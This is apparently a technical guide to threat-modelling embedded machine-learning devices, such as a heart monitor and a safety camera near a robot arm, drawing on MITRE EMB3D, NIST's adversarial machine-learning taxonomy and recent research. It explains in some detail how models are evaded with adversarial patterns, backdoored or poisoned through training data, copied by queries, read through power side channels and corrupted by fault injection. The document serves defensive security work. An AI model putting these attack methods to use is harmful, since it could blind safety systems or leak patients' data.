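The threat list misses the main problem, TID-211, which comes from a different property, "Device has firmware or software that is not cryptographically checked for integrity validation". Nobody ticked that box because the firmware does have a cryptographic check. But both properties apply to this monitor, since its firmware is checked and its model is not. Answering the update questions for each file the device accepts, rather than once for the whole device, would fix this.

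The hash does not protect the monitor, because someone who changes the model can compute a new hash and send it along. MITRE's *TID-211* counts devices with a hash check but no signature as susceptible. Having the phone app check a signature for the monitor would not help, because an attacker could pretend to be the phone. *TID-211* also covers devices that rely on another machine for the check.

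The entry lists three consequences of malicious firmware: the attacker can disable the device, install harmful logic or make the device easier to study. The first two also apply to a model. A file that the runtime cannot read leaves the monitor without a model, and altered weights could make it miss one dangerous rhythm while it handles all others correctly. New weights alone do not give the attacker control of the operating system, but they may be harder to notice than malicious firmware because the device's firmware is still genuine and its signature still valid. If the maker stores the model separately, reinstalling the firmware does not remove the bad weights.

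MITRE rates TID-211 as an observed adversarial technique. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, Sandworm Team overwrote the firmware of network gateways to disable them. A spying group infected the firmware of hard drives. These attacks show that capable attackers use unprotected update routes, but not that anyone has replaced the model in a medical device. The team can treat the route as proven and should judge separately who would want to use it to harm a wearer.

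The flaw still occurs. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-53520* (2025) describes equipment from EG4, a maker of solar power products, that accepts firmware from a website, a USB dongle, a cloud service or a serial cable and installs it without an integrity check. The record lists the weakness as "Download of Code Without Integrity Check", but EMB3D links TID-211 to CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". The CWE entry in EMB3D is therefore a first suggestion, and the team may find a closer one.

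EMB3D sorts mitigations into three tiers. *Foundational* mitigations are already used on comparable devices and need no extra hardware. *Intermediate* mitigations are established elsewhere, such as in phones, and may need new hardware. *Leading* mitigations exist at least as working prototypes. Hahn and colleagues advise starting with the foundational tier.

The foundational answer here is secure updating, which MITRE's *MID-026* divides into four functions. All four apply to a model, with some adjustments:

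- **Authenticity:** The maker signs a hash of the whole file with a private key, and the monitor verifies the signature with a public key that it already holds. An attacker can still compute a hash but cannot sign it. The signed file should also contain the device type, the version and the preprocessing settings, because genuine weights give wrong answers if the code before them scales the heart signal differently.
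- **Encryption:** An encrypted connection is enough only if the file goes straight to the device. Here the phone stores it on the way, so the maker should encrypt the file itself. Otherwise anyone with the app can copy the model, which is the threat in MITRE's *TID-215*.
- **Control over when updates start:** Only an authorised party should be able to start one. An attacker who can trigger an update at will could take the monitor offline during a heart attack.
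- **Rollback protection:** MITRE treats this as optional, but without it the monitor would accept an old, flawed model with a valid signature. A maker may still have good reason to go back when a new model performs worse on patients than the last one. It can do both by signing the old weights again under a higher version number.

The interface in Arm's *Security Risk Assessment* lets one service on the device manage several firmware components. The model could be one of them, so the maker does not need a second update system for it.

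The team then runs the procedure again. The monitor no longer has the property that led to TID-211, but TID-213 now applies to the model as well as the firmware, because the new check could be badly written. MID-026 comes with a list of five threats to the cryptography behind it, such as extraction of the device's secrets. A signature check at installation does not stop an attacker with physical access to the monitor from rewriting the storage chip afterwards, so to counter TID-108 the monitor has to verify the model at every start.

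### When to use EMB3D and when to use ESTM

MITRE's other catalogue for these devices, the *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix 3.0* (ESTM, 2025), lists attackers' actions by goal. It covers systems from aircraft electronics to critical infrastructure. It does not start from a list of the device's parts or provide mitigations.

For the unsigned model, the maker can use EMB3D to get from the missing signature to a known threat and a standard remedy, while ESTM lets the maker ask what the attacker did before supplying the file and would do next. EMB3D excludes such sequences by design. If an attacker extracts a key from one device and uses it to log in to another, Hahn and colleagues count two separate threats.

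EMB3D is therefore the better choice while the maker is still selecting parts and can change the design. ESTM is more useful later, when the team has a list of threats and wants to know how an attacker might combine them, or when testers are planning an exercise. A team could start with ESTM, but it would have to work out for itself which attacker behaviours its hardware permits and what to do about them.

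### Failures in which every component works

EMB3D is good at finding threats that follow from a visible feature. Two teams that select the same features get the same list, regardless of what they remember about debugging ports or shared memory. But the list depends only on the device, not its use, so a camera that counts cars gets the same threats as an identical camera that stops a robot arm. Hahn and colleagues left out the device's role on purpose because makers often sell one product for many purposes. The team therefore has to consider the consequences when it rates the threats.

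The procedure cannot reveal a failure in which every component works as its designers intended. For example, the patterned jacket would still hide its wearer from a camera with signed firmware, a signed model, protected memory, a closed debugging port and an encrypted network connection. None of the 81 threats covers this case, because each involves an attacker who gets into, reads, changes or blocks some part of the device.

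EMB3D's rules would allow an entry for the jacket. Hahn and colleagues define a threat as an action that an attacker may use to achieve some effect on a device, and note that attackers sometimes use normal functions rather than flaws. A convincing laboratory demonstration would qualify as a proof of concept. MITRE also accepts submissions from the public, so the missing entry could be added. The mitigations would still be a poor fit, because EMB3D accepts only mechanisms built into the device, which rules out a light curtain in front of the robot arm.

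Until then, a team can show the gap by writing the matching EMB3D numbers into each cell of its inventory. For the heart monitor, most cells for the model file, the weights in memory and the update path are quick to fill. The row for training data stays empty because the data never reaches the device. The cell for the integrity of inputs has entries for an attacker who intercepts the signal on a wire, but none for one who changes what the electrodes measure.

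## Adding threats that act through inputs and training data

An attacker who changes what the heart monitor's electrodes measure needs no flaw in the device, so the team also needs a list of attacks on the model itself. NIST publishes one under the number AI 100-2 E2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. They treat generative AI separately. The person detector and the heart monitor are predictive AI, models that classify or estimate, and the list for these is as follows:

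| Heading | What the attacker achieves | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (NISTAML.01) | The model becomes useless or slow | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks |
| Integrity (NISTAML.02) | The model gives answers that suit the attacker | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, model poisoning |
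| Privacy (NISTAML.03) | The attacker learns about the training data or the model | Model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference, property inference |
| Supply chain (NISTAML.05) | A supplier's model arrives already altered | Model poisoning |

Poisoning happens during training, and most of the other attacks happen after deployment. A backdoor attack usually involves both stages, because the attacker first alters the training data and later gives the deployed model an input containing the trigger.

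A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can only give it inputs and see its outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. On an embedded device, an attacker's level of access can change over time. Someone who buys a heart monitor starts with black-box access and can then get close to white-box access by reading the weights out of memory. A maker who cannot keep the weights secret should therefore assume a white-box attacker.

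The headings in NIST's list overlap, and Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out that model poisoning has three different numbers. Their guide for Japan's AI Safety Institute, *Securing AI Systems*, instead sorts attacks by technical method and matches each method to entries in NIST's list and in ATLAS. A device maker can do the same, entering each method once with the NIST numbers beside it. In June 2025 NIST announced that the page where the index of Vassilev and colleagues begins contained an error, so these numbers are worth checking for corrections.

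### Adversarial examples

NIST's term for an attack with adversarial examples is evasion. Let *x* be an image, *y* the correct answer and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. Training changes the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

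The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the model most wrong without altering any value in the image by more than *ε*. Researchers often set *ε* to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a change people hardly notice.

Such small changes can be enough because an image has so many values. The person detector takes in 307,200. Suppose that changing one value by one step moves the "person" score by 0.0000002. An attacker who moves every value by 8 steps, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.49. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the arm keeps moving. The effects of random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out.

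The attacker therefore has to know which direction to change each value. They can compute this from the weights if they have white-box access, or estimate it from queries if they have black-box access. Recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also compute the changes on a different model and hope that they carry over, which often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

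Someone standing in front of a camera cannot set pixel values directly, so physical attacks use objects. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. The attacker can change a small area as much as they like, but the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so they maximise the model's average loss over many of these conditions. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they evaluate many boxes of different sizes, and an attack meant to hide a person has to succeed in every box that covers that person.

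A camera's blur and noise can hide faint changes, which makes the attack harder. But the fixed camera above the robot arm records the same scene from the same angle all day, so an attacker's pattern needs to work under fewer conditions than a sticker on a road sign does.

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate per image, but the arm stops if the detector finds a person in any frame. Someone who takes three seconds to walk past a camera running at 30 frames per second appears in 90 frames. A jacket that hides its wearer in 95% of frames would hide them in all 90 only about 1% of the time if the detector's misses were independent. Misses tend to cluster, so the maker has to measure the real figure on video.

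**Quantised arithmetic.** Quantising a model to 8 bits can block attacks that compute the best direction in which to change the input, but attacks that need only the model's final answers can still fool it. In an 8-bit model, small changes to the input often leave the output unchanged, and then it jumps. An attacker who tries to compute the best direction gets zero on the flat parts and no defined answer at the jumps. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Costa and Pinto in which one such attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier from 88.3% to 24.7% but did not affect the 8-bit version. In the same tests, an attack that used only the model's final answers lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy from 87.5% to 6.5%.

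A pattern that fools the machine-learning model on one camera should fool every camera running the same model until the maker replaces that model. Many small devices never receive a replacement.

Vassilev and colleagues consider three defences promising. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. It suits small devices because the extra computation happens during training, although the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input and comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, but a camera that barely has time for one inference per frame cannot run the dozens this requires. Formal verification proves that no small change alters the answer, but it scales poorly to large networks. Neither guarantee covers a patterned jacket, which changes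 part of the image a great deal.

### Copying a model by queries

In model extraction, the attacker collects the model's outputs for many inputs and trains an imitation on them. The imitation does not need to have the same weights. The attacker may want to use it instead of paying for the original, or as a white-box stand-in for computing adversarial examples. Recovering a model from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions serves the same purposes but belongs with the threats to the chip.

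An embedded device usually lacks the query limits and monitoring that protect online models, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can bypass these protections even where they exist. A safety camera could not refuse queries because it has to process every frame, which at 30 frames per second amounts to 2.6 million queries a day.

Huckelberry and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with such access. They used three commercial microcontroller boards from the NUCLEO series and two 8-bit models from a standard benchmark for small devices. One sorts small pictures into ten classes, and the other decides whether a picture contains a person. They assumed that the attacker has the device for a limited time, cannot read its firmware and sees only the model's final answer, without a confidence score.

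The researchers replaced the camera with a second microcontroller, which sent pictures straight to the board and read the answers from an output pin. They sent 50,000 pictures from the data set the model was trained on and used the answers to train an imitation, which agreed with the original on 79% to 84% of pictures. The imitation was not quantised, so they could compute adversarial examples on it in the ordinary way. They made these examples from 1,000 test pictures, with *ε* at 8/255, and gave them to the original model.

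| | Ten classes | Person or no person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy under the more successful of two attacks | 38.0% | 73.4% |
| Time for 50,000 queries, fastest board | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Time for 50,000 queries, slowest board | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |

The times were projected from 1,000 timed queries. They are plausible, since a sensor running at 30 frames per second takes 28 minutes to deliver 50,000 images. The most query-efficient rival method would have taken 9 to 136 hours on these boards, and it requires confidence scores. Keeping the scores secret is therefore sensible, but it does not stop extraction.

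The attack did much less damage to the person detector, which is the closer match to the camera above the robot arm. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with two classes has only one boundary to cross, which may be farther away, and that the attacker learns less from a yes-or-no answer. They also conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised models. Their figures do not support this well, because the same attack lowered the unquantised ten-class model's accuracy by 44.6 percentage points, against 47.3 for the 8-bit version. The quantised models do differ in that some older attacks fail on them.

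Two of the study's assumptions matter for a threat model. First, the attacker had the original training pictures. This is realistic for person detection, where large public collections exist, but much less so for a clinic's private heart recordings. Second, every altered picture was fed directly into the device, bypassing the lens. The paper mentions stickers and printed clothing as possible uses but did not test them. It shows that an afternoon with a purchased device is enough to make a useful copy of a small model, but not how well the resulting examples work in front of someone else's camera.

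Queries can also reveal training data. A model usually has a lower loss on examples it was trained on, so an attacker who already has a patient's recording can check whether the loss is unusually low. This attack is called membership inference. If a monitor was trained on patients with one rare disease, it would reveal the patient's diagnosis. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, protects against membership inference but somewhat reduces accuracy, and it does not prevent an attacker from copying the model. The maker has to decide whether to use it before the first sale.

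### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data or the model before the device ships. If this makes the model worse overall, the maker will probably notice in testing. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor changes it whenever the input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests can miss both.

To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger *t* to some of the training images and gives them a false label *y*\*. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

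Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*\*)

The first sum covers the clean images and the second covers the altered ones. A network with millions of weights can usually do well on both, so its accuracy on clean test images barely drops. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels and alters only the images. The attack typically needs more poisoned images, but a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

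A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday object. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings cause the false answer. For the camera above the robot arm, the trigger could be a helmet of a certain colour and the false answer "no person". A backdoor's creator chooses the trigger and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be simpler and more reliable in front of a real camera than an adversarial pattern, which has to exploit errors the model already has.

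A backdoor is most likely to enter through a pretrained model. Many makers download a model that someone else trained on a large data set, then fine-tune it (train it further) on their own images. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers on clean data, so a maker can ship a backdoor even if all its own images are trustworthy.

Finding a backdoor in a trained model is hard. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, but they generally assume a fixed pattern. Others train a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which requires thousands of example models. Even in theory, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. A network learns "people in orange helmets are not people" from examples, just as it learns "things with wheels are vehicles". The maker should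 therefore control where models and data come from, restrict who can change them, and keep signed records of each version. Any backdoor test should include the quantised model, because quantisation changes the weights after the model is downloaded.

The real-life poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, which all kept learning from what users sent them. An embedded camera with fixed weights does not learn from what it sees, so passers-by cannot poison it. Poisoning becomes possible if the maker collects recordings from customers to train the next version, because an attacker can buy a device and contribute false recordings. Attack detectors in industrial plants are also vulnerable, because operators often retrain them on recent sensor data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant.

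Because these devices are rarely updated, a backdoor in the model remains for years. An attacker may also be able to create a backdoor after delivery by flipping bits in the device's memory, which is a threat to the chip.

### Inputs that cost time or energy

An input can also do harm by slowing the model down. The most common attack in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) increases the number of intermediate items the device must process. In an ordinary object detector, the network takes about the same time for every image, but the code that merges duplicate boxes can take much longer when there are more boxes, because it may have to compare each box with every other. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 pairs, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million. The attacker therefore alters the image so that the detector reports thousands of phantom objects.

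Whether this matters depends on the deadline. Let *T* be the normal time per frame, *D* the deadline, *s* the share of *T* that the attacked step takes up and *A* the factor by which the attack slows that step. If the steps run one after another, Gu and colleagues show that a frame is late only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*s*

Suppose the robot-arm camera needs 25 milliseconds per frame, including 2.5 milliseconds for the attacked step. To make the camera miss a 33-millisecond deadline, an attack has to make that step take more than 4.2 times as long, or more than 31 times as long if the deadline is 100 milliseconds. The maker therefore needs the product's own timings and deadline to judge how much a published slowdown factor matters.

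The survey's most useful measurements on edge hardware are of object trackers running on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots and vehicles. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, so it also carries phantom objects into later frames. SlowTrack and TrackFlood are attacks, and TrackShield is a defence that limits how many objects enter the tracker's matching step.

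| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. Every frame missed a 50-millisecond deadline. |
| SlowTrack against TrackShield | Tracking took 6.3 milliseconds, and 0.7% of frames were late. The defence itself cost about 1 millisecond per frame. |
| TrackFlood, faint changes (8/255) | With one common tracker, the whole process took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long. No frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline. |
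| TrackFlood, strong changes (32/255) | The whole process took up to 13.5 times as long, and every frame was late. |

These attacks can overwhelm real edge hardware, but TrackFlood did so only with changes four times as strong as the usual limit. SlowTrack also ruined the tracker's accuracy. TrackShield keeps the tracker's results on time during an attack but does not restore their accuracy.

Where a limit is applied matters as much as its size. A popular detector library lets users cap the number of detections, by default at 300, but it applies the cap after merging duplicates, when the slow work is already done. A cap applied before merging limits the work but may discard real people in a crowded scene. The maker also has to decide what happens when a result is late or the cap takes effect. Stopping the robot arm is safe but lets an attacker halt production.

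Poisoned training data and altered inputs can make battery-powered devices use more energy. Gu and colleagues report that poisoned training raised the energy per inference by up to 57% in a simulated accelerator that skips zeros. If inference accounts for a fifth of the heart monitor's energy use, that increase would shorten a ten-day battery life to nine days. Altered inputs seem to have less effect on ordinary image classifiers, since a later study found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

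Devices that run several models in a row are more exposed to attacks that add computation. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied a traffic camera whose detector passes each person to one model and each car to a licence-plate reader that needs 32 times as much computation. An attacker can cause far more delay by making the detector report phantom cars than phantom people. In a similar wildlife camera, the attack raised the energy used per image from 0.04 to 1,720 joules. These systems used untrained weights, so the figures show how much extra work the design allows, and a real product may behave differently. In a more realistic version of the traffic camera, the attack cut throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Limiting the queue between the models restored throughput but discarded 96.7% of the detections.

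### Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Many engineers doubt that anyone will carry out such attacks on a real product, and some evidence supports them. The EVADE project, which Gu and colleagues discuss, tested four published attacks on the merging step, using 15 detector models and seven hardware platforms. Patterns made for one version or size of a detector did not work on another, and patterns meant to work on any image failed on a different data set. Each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of reported detections. EVADE also concluded that the attacks cannot produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor does the merging.

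Attackers do fool models in practice, but mostly by simpler means than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. One man used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service. In a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

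Researchers have also tested optimised attacks physically. One team projected patterns into a camera's view and delayed its results by 2.5 seconds on average, though the collisions it reports happened in a simulator. Another used false messages from other vehicles to delay a test vehicle by more than 3 seconds per frame. None of the perception attacks in the survey took place on a public road.

The best argument for dismissing these attacks, that they do not carry over from one model to another, is weaker for embedded devices than for most other systems. An attacker can buy a camera that runs the same model at the same resolution and settings as the victim's, and tune the pattern on it. The reward is also larger if one pattern works on every unit sold. The maker of a widely sold safety device should therefore take optimised attacks seriously, but it should still begin its tests with simple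 tricks, such as an umbrella, a large cardboard box or a blanket over the head, because any intruder can try these without a copy of the model.

### New kinds of flaw and old ones

Some of these threats have close relatives in ordinary software, and the team can reuse what it knows about them:

| Threat | Closest older flaw | What the learned model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | None that fits well | The input is valid and the software works as designed, but the answer is wrong |
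| Backdoor in a model | Malicious code in a supplier's component | There is no code to inspect |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering with stored data | Small changes with correct labels can be enough |
| Copying by queries | Disclosure of secrets | The secret leaks through answers that the device has to give |
| Membership inference | Disclosure of personal data through published statistics | The model stands in for the statistics |
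| Latency or energy attack | Input that triggers an unusually slow path in a program | The attacker can compute such inputs from the model |

Adversarial examples are a new kind of flaw, listed in CWE as CWE-1039. Backdoors are partly new. They reach the device through the supply chain, like other malicious components, but the flaw is in what the network has learned. The remaining threats involve old kinds of flaw, but their target is new.

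A latency attack can have a definite fix because the maker can limit the work per frame and show by analysis that the code stays within the limit. Retraining a detector against the patterned jacket does not provide the same assurance.

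## Adding threats that act through the chip and the memory

Physical attacks matter much more for embedded devices than for machines in a data centre, because they are easier to carry out. Someone who buys a heart monitor can open it, attach instruments to the circuit board and leave it running for a month, but in a data centre they would have to get past guards and locked racks. An attacker can steal the model using a unit from a shop, but to harm a particular wearer or disable a particular robot arm, they have to reach that device, usually while it is working.

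Many of the methods come from attacks on cryptographic keys. A 128-bit key is short, but the attacker must recover it exactly, because nothing decrypts if one bit is wrong. The person detector's three million weights take far longer to recover, but approximate values are enough. Reading a weight of 26 steps as 25 causes an error of the same order as the rounding in quantisation, and the model still works after that rounding. Even the architecture alone (the number, type and size of the layers) saves work for someone training an imitation. A maker can also give each monitor its own key and revoke one that leaks, but the weights are the same in every monitor and cannot be revoked.

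### Reading a model from its power use

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the numbers it processes. EMB3D lists these side channels as TID-101 and TID-102. An attacker who knows the input can work out which value of a weight best explains the measurements. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attack is difficult mainly because of measurement noise and the number of weights.

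Researchers have recovered weights from many kinds of embedded chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) lists Arm Cortex-M microcontrollers, Nvidia's Jetson computers, accelerators of the same type as Google's TPU, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures). One attack recovered a model from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator even though the accelerator's design was encrypted.

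Software on the device can sometimes reveal the architecture without any instruments. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified a network's architecture from the running times of its operations on an Arm Mali G52 graphics processor. It was correct in every case when the compiler settings were fixed, and in 97.2% of cases when the operation names were hidden. Another attack used information from the processor's shared cache to make copying the model up to 5.8 times as effective. Both attacks belong in the "code on the device" row of the access grid.

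Power use can also reveal whether a particular recording was in the training data, even if the device shows no output. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested this in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, using small image classifiers on two microcontrollers, the 32-bit STM32F3 and the 8-bit XMEGA. Their attacker holds the device, feeds it a chosen image and measures its power use. The attacker also knows the model's architecture and the image's correct label, and has data similar to the training data and a second device with the same chip.

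On the second device the attacker runs models of their own, to learn how power use differs between images a model was trained on and images it has never seen. Sanjaya and Mishra used four such models and 16,000 power traces, each the average of five measurements. The target then has to process each candidate image only five times. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the simpler of their two network types the results were as follows:

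| Images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | AUC, STM32F3 | AUC, XMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR10) | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Objects and animals (CINIC10) | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The attack works best on models that generalise too poorly to sell. The CINIC10 model classifies 19% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes, so it has mostly memorised its training set. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only images that the model classified correctly, the AUC on the STM32F3 fell from 0.91 to 0.69. For the digits, training on 5,000 images instead of 2,000 lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.57.

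The AUC also makes the attack look stronger than it is when few of the candidates are in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack on the CINIC10 model found 20% of the training images. Suppose an attacker has recordings from 1,000 patients, and the heart monitor's maker trained the model on recordings from 10 of those patients. The same rates would give the attacker 2 correct names and about 10 wrong ones. On the digit model, the attack found only 1.4% of the training images at the same false-alarm rate, which is hardly better than chance.

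The defence with the least overhead is therefore a model that does as well on new data as on its training data, which adds none at run time. Hiding the confidence scores does not stop this attack, and neither does protecting only the last step, in which the device picks the class with the highest score, because the attack still worked without that part of the trace. Sanjaya and Mishra tested only images, so the risk for heart recordings is uncertain. The maker should rate the threat on the assumption that the attacker owns the monitor, since the attack works on any unit with the same model.

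Some membership leaks do not require a probe. GATEBLEED, an attack that North Carolina State University (2025) announced, uses the delays that occur when an accelerator in a server processor switches off idle parts to save power. The training data is not stored on the chip, so encrypting the memory would not prevent the leak.

### Protecting an accelerator that is already on the market

Designers of cryptographic chips often protect them by splitting each secret value into random parts (masking) or shuffling the order of operations. Kurian and colleagues point out that protecting neural networks this way requires changes to the hardware, firmware or compiler. These defences therefore don't help a manufacturer that has already built Google's Edge TPU into a product. Speed is also an obstacle on microcontrollers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking too demanding for these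 chips, although secure boot and locks against reading the memory remain feasible.

Kurian and colleagues instead change the training to produce several versions of each layer's weights that give nearly the same results but differ as much as possible from one another. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every inference. The Edge TPU cannot skip computations on command, so in a convolutional layer it computes all the versions, multiplies the chosen result by one and the others by zero, and adds them up. This extra computation accounts for most of the overhead.

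To measure leakage, they recorded the chip's radiation in two sets of runs, one with the same input every time and one with random inputs, and compared the sets with a *t*-score:

*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂)

Here *μ* is the mean of a set, *σ*² its variance and *N* the number of measurements. Engineers count the leakage as detectable when *t* is above 4.5. Switching between dissimilar weights does not change the difference between the means, but it raises the variances, so *t* falls.

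On a small digit classifier with two versions per layer, the peak score of the second layer fell from 312 to 101, while that of the first layer fell only from 155 to 152. The first layer works directly on the input, and the defence hides weights rather than inputs. Time and storage costs varied widely:

| Model | Versions per layer | Change in accuracy | Time per inference | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
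| Digit classifier | 2 | +0.6 points | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 2.3 times |
| Digit classifier | 8 | −0.5 points | 2.2 → 11.3 ms | 4.3 times |
| Small image classifier | 2 | −0.5 points | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 points | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 1.04 times |

This slows the attacker down but may not stop them. The *t*-score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so about 9.5 times as many would raise the second layer's score from 101 back to 312. Collecting them would take two hours of inference instead of four minutes, which is not much for someone who owns the device. Kurian and colleagues also tried eight very dissimilar versions. Most of the second layer's scores then stayed below 4.5, with a peak slightly above it, and the first layer peaked at 42. But this test used 20,000 measurements, against 100,000 in the other, and with 100,000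 both peaks would be about 2.2 times as high.

For the camera above the robot arm, the delay from this defence could be worse than the theft of the model. If its 25 milliseconds per frame grew as much as EfficientNet's time did, each frame would take about 79 milliseconds and miss a 33-millisecond deadline. Hiding the weights would also not stop an attacker from designing a patterned jacket. A stolen model helps with that, but so does a useful imitation, which Huckelberry and colleagues made from a few hours of queries without measuring anything. A maker who cares most about the people near the arm could reasonably leave this defence out.

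### Flipped bits and skipped instructions

A fault attack makes the chip compute or store a wrong value. How much harm one wrong bit does depends on its position. An 8-bit weight normally uses two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a step size of 0.02, a weight of 5 steps changes as follows:

| Bits | Steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|
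| 00000101 (original) | 5 | 0.10 |
| 00000100 (lowest bit flipped) | 4 | 0.08 |
| 10000101 (top bit flipped) | −123 | −2.46 |

If this weight multiplies an activation of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit lowers the result by 0.01 and flipping the top bit lowers it by 1.28. The smaller error disappears among the rounding errors, but the larger one may change the model's answer, depending on how later layers process it.

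Quantisation limits the damage, because a single bit flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments by Breier and others, 8-bit integers withstood single faults better than floating-point numbers.

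Models also tolerate faults better than cryptography does. In an early attack on the RSA signature system, one correct and one faulty signature were enough to forge signatures. The first laser attacks on neural networks needed 5 to 15 faults even for toy networks, and worked less well as the networks grew. An attacker who can choose which bit to corrupt is more dangerous. Hommes and colleagues cite a finding that most models have at least one parameter that, when corrupted, reduces accuracy by more than 90%.

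The access required depends on the method. Lasers need a laboratory and an opened chip (profile A4). Voltage changes and electromagnetic pulses need possession of the device, but the equipment can be cheap and the chip stays closed (A3). Rowhammer, the attack through repeated memory access that EMB3D covers in TID-110, needs only code on the device (A2). How long a fault lasts, and what can detect it, depends on where it strikes:

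| Place of the fault | Duration | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Until someone rewrites the file | A signature check at every start |
| Weights in working memory | Until the device reloads the model | Error-correcting memory, or repeated hash checks |
| One calculation or instruction | Usually one inference | Running the inference twice and comparing |

Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier experiments with physical faults, of which 15 aimed to cause wrong answers and two aimed to copy the model. In one of them, Bhasin and Picek disturbed Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator, without knowing its internal design, and 21% of their attempts succeeded. Goswami and others corrupted weights stored on an FPGA board and lowered accuracy by up to 40%. Lee and others made a Cortex-M4 microcontroller skip part of its last step, so that it put every input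 in class 0. If class 0 in the camera's model meant "no person", this fault would be enough to keep the robot arm moving.

Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor that a hardware fault triggers. They first studied how a fault changes the data inside a Cortex-M4, then trained the network to give an answer of the attacker's choice when that change appears in its intermediate results. The model behaves normally until someone causes the fault during an inference. They demonstrated this on digit and small-image classifiers, with electromagnetic pulses and with voltage changes. Backdoor detectors that look for a trigger in the input missed it. An adapted detector could find it, but only by assuming a good deal about the fault.

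The attacker has to tamper with the model before delivery and later get close to the working device. Someone who can tamper with the model could usually choose a coloured helmet as the trigger instead, without needing to get close to the device, so for most products this attack is less likely than an ordinary backdoor. Its advantage is that the camera's recordings would show nothing unusual, which matters if investigators will examine them. If attackers can run code on the device, the model can be clean when it leaves the factory, because several methods, starting with TBT, search for a few bits in memory that create a backdoor when Rowhammer flips them.

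None of the defences against faults is complete. Running every inference twice catches a fault that affects only one run, because integer arithmetic gives identical results for identical inputs. Doing so would raise the camera's time per frame from 25 to almost 50 milliseconds. If inference uses a fifth of the heart monitor's energy, running it twice would reduce a ten-day battery life to a little over eight days.

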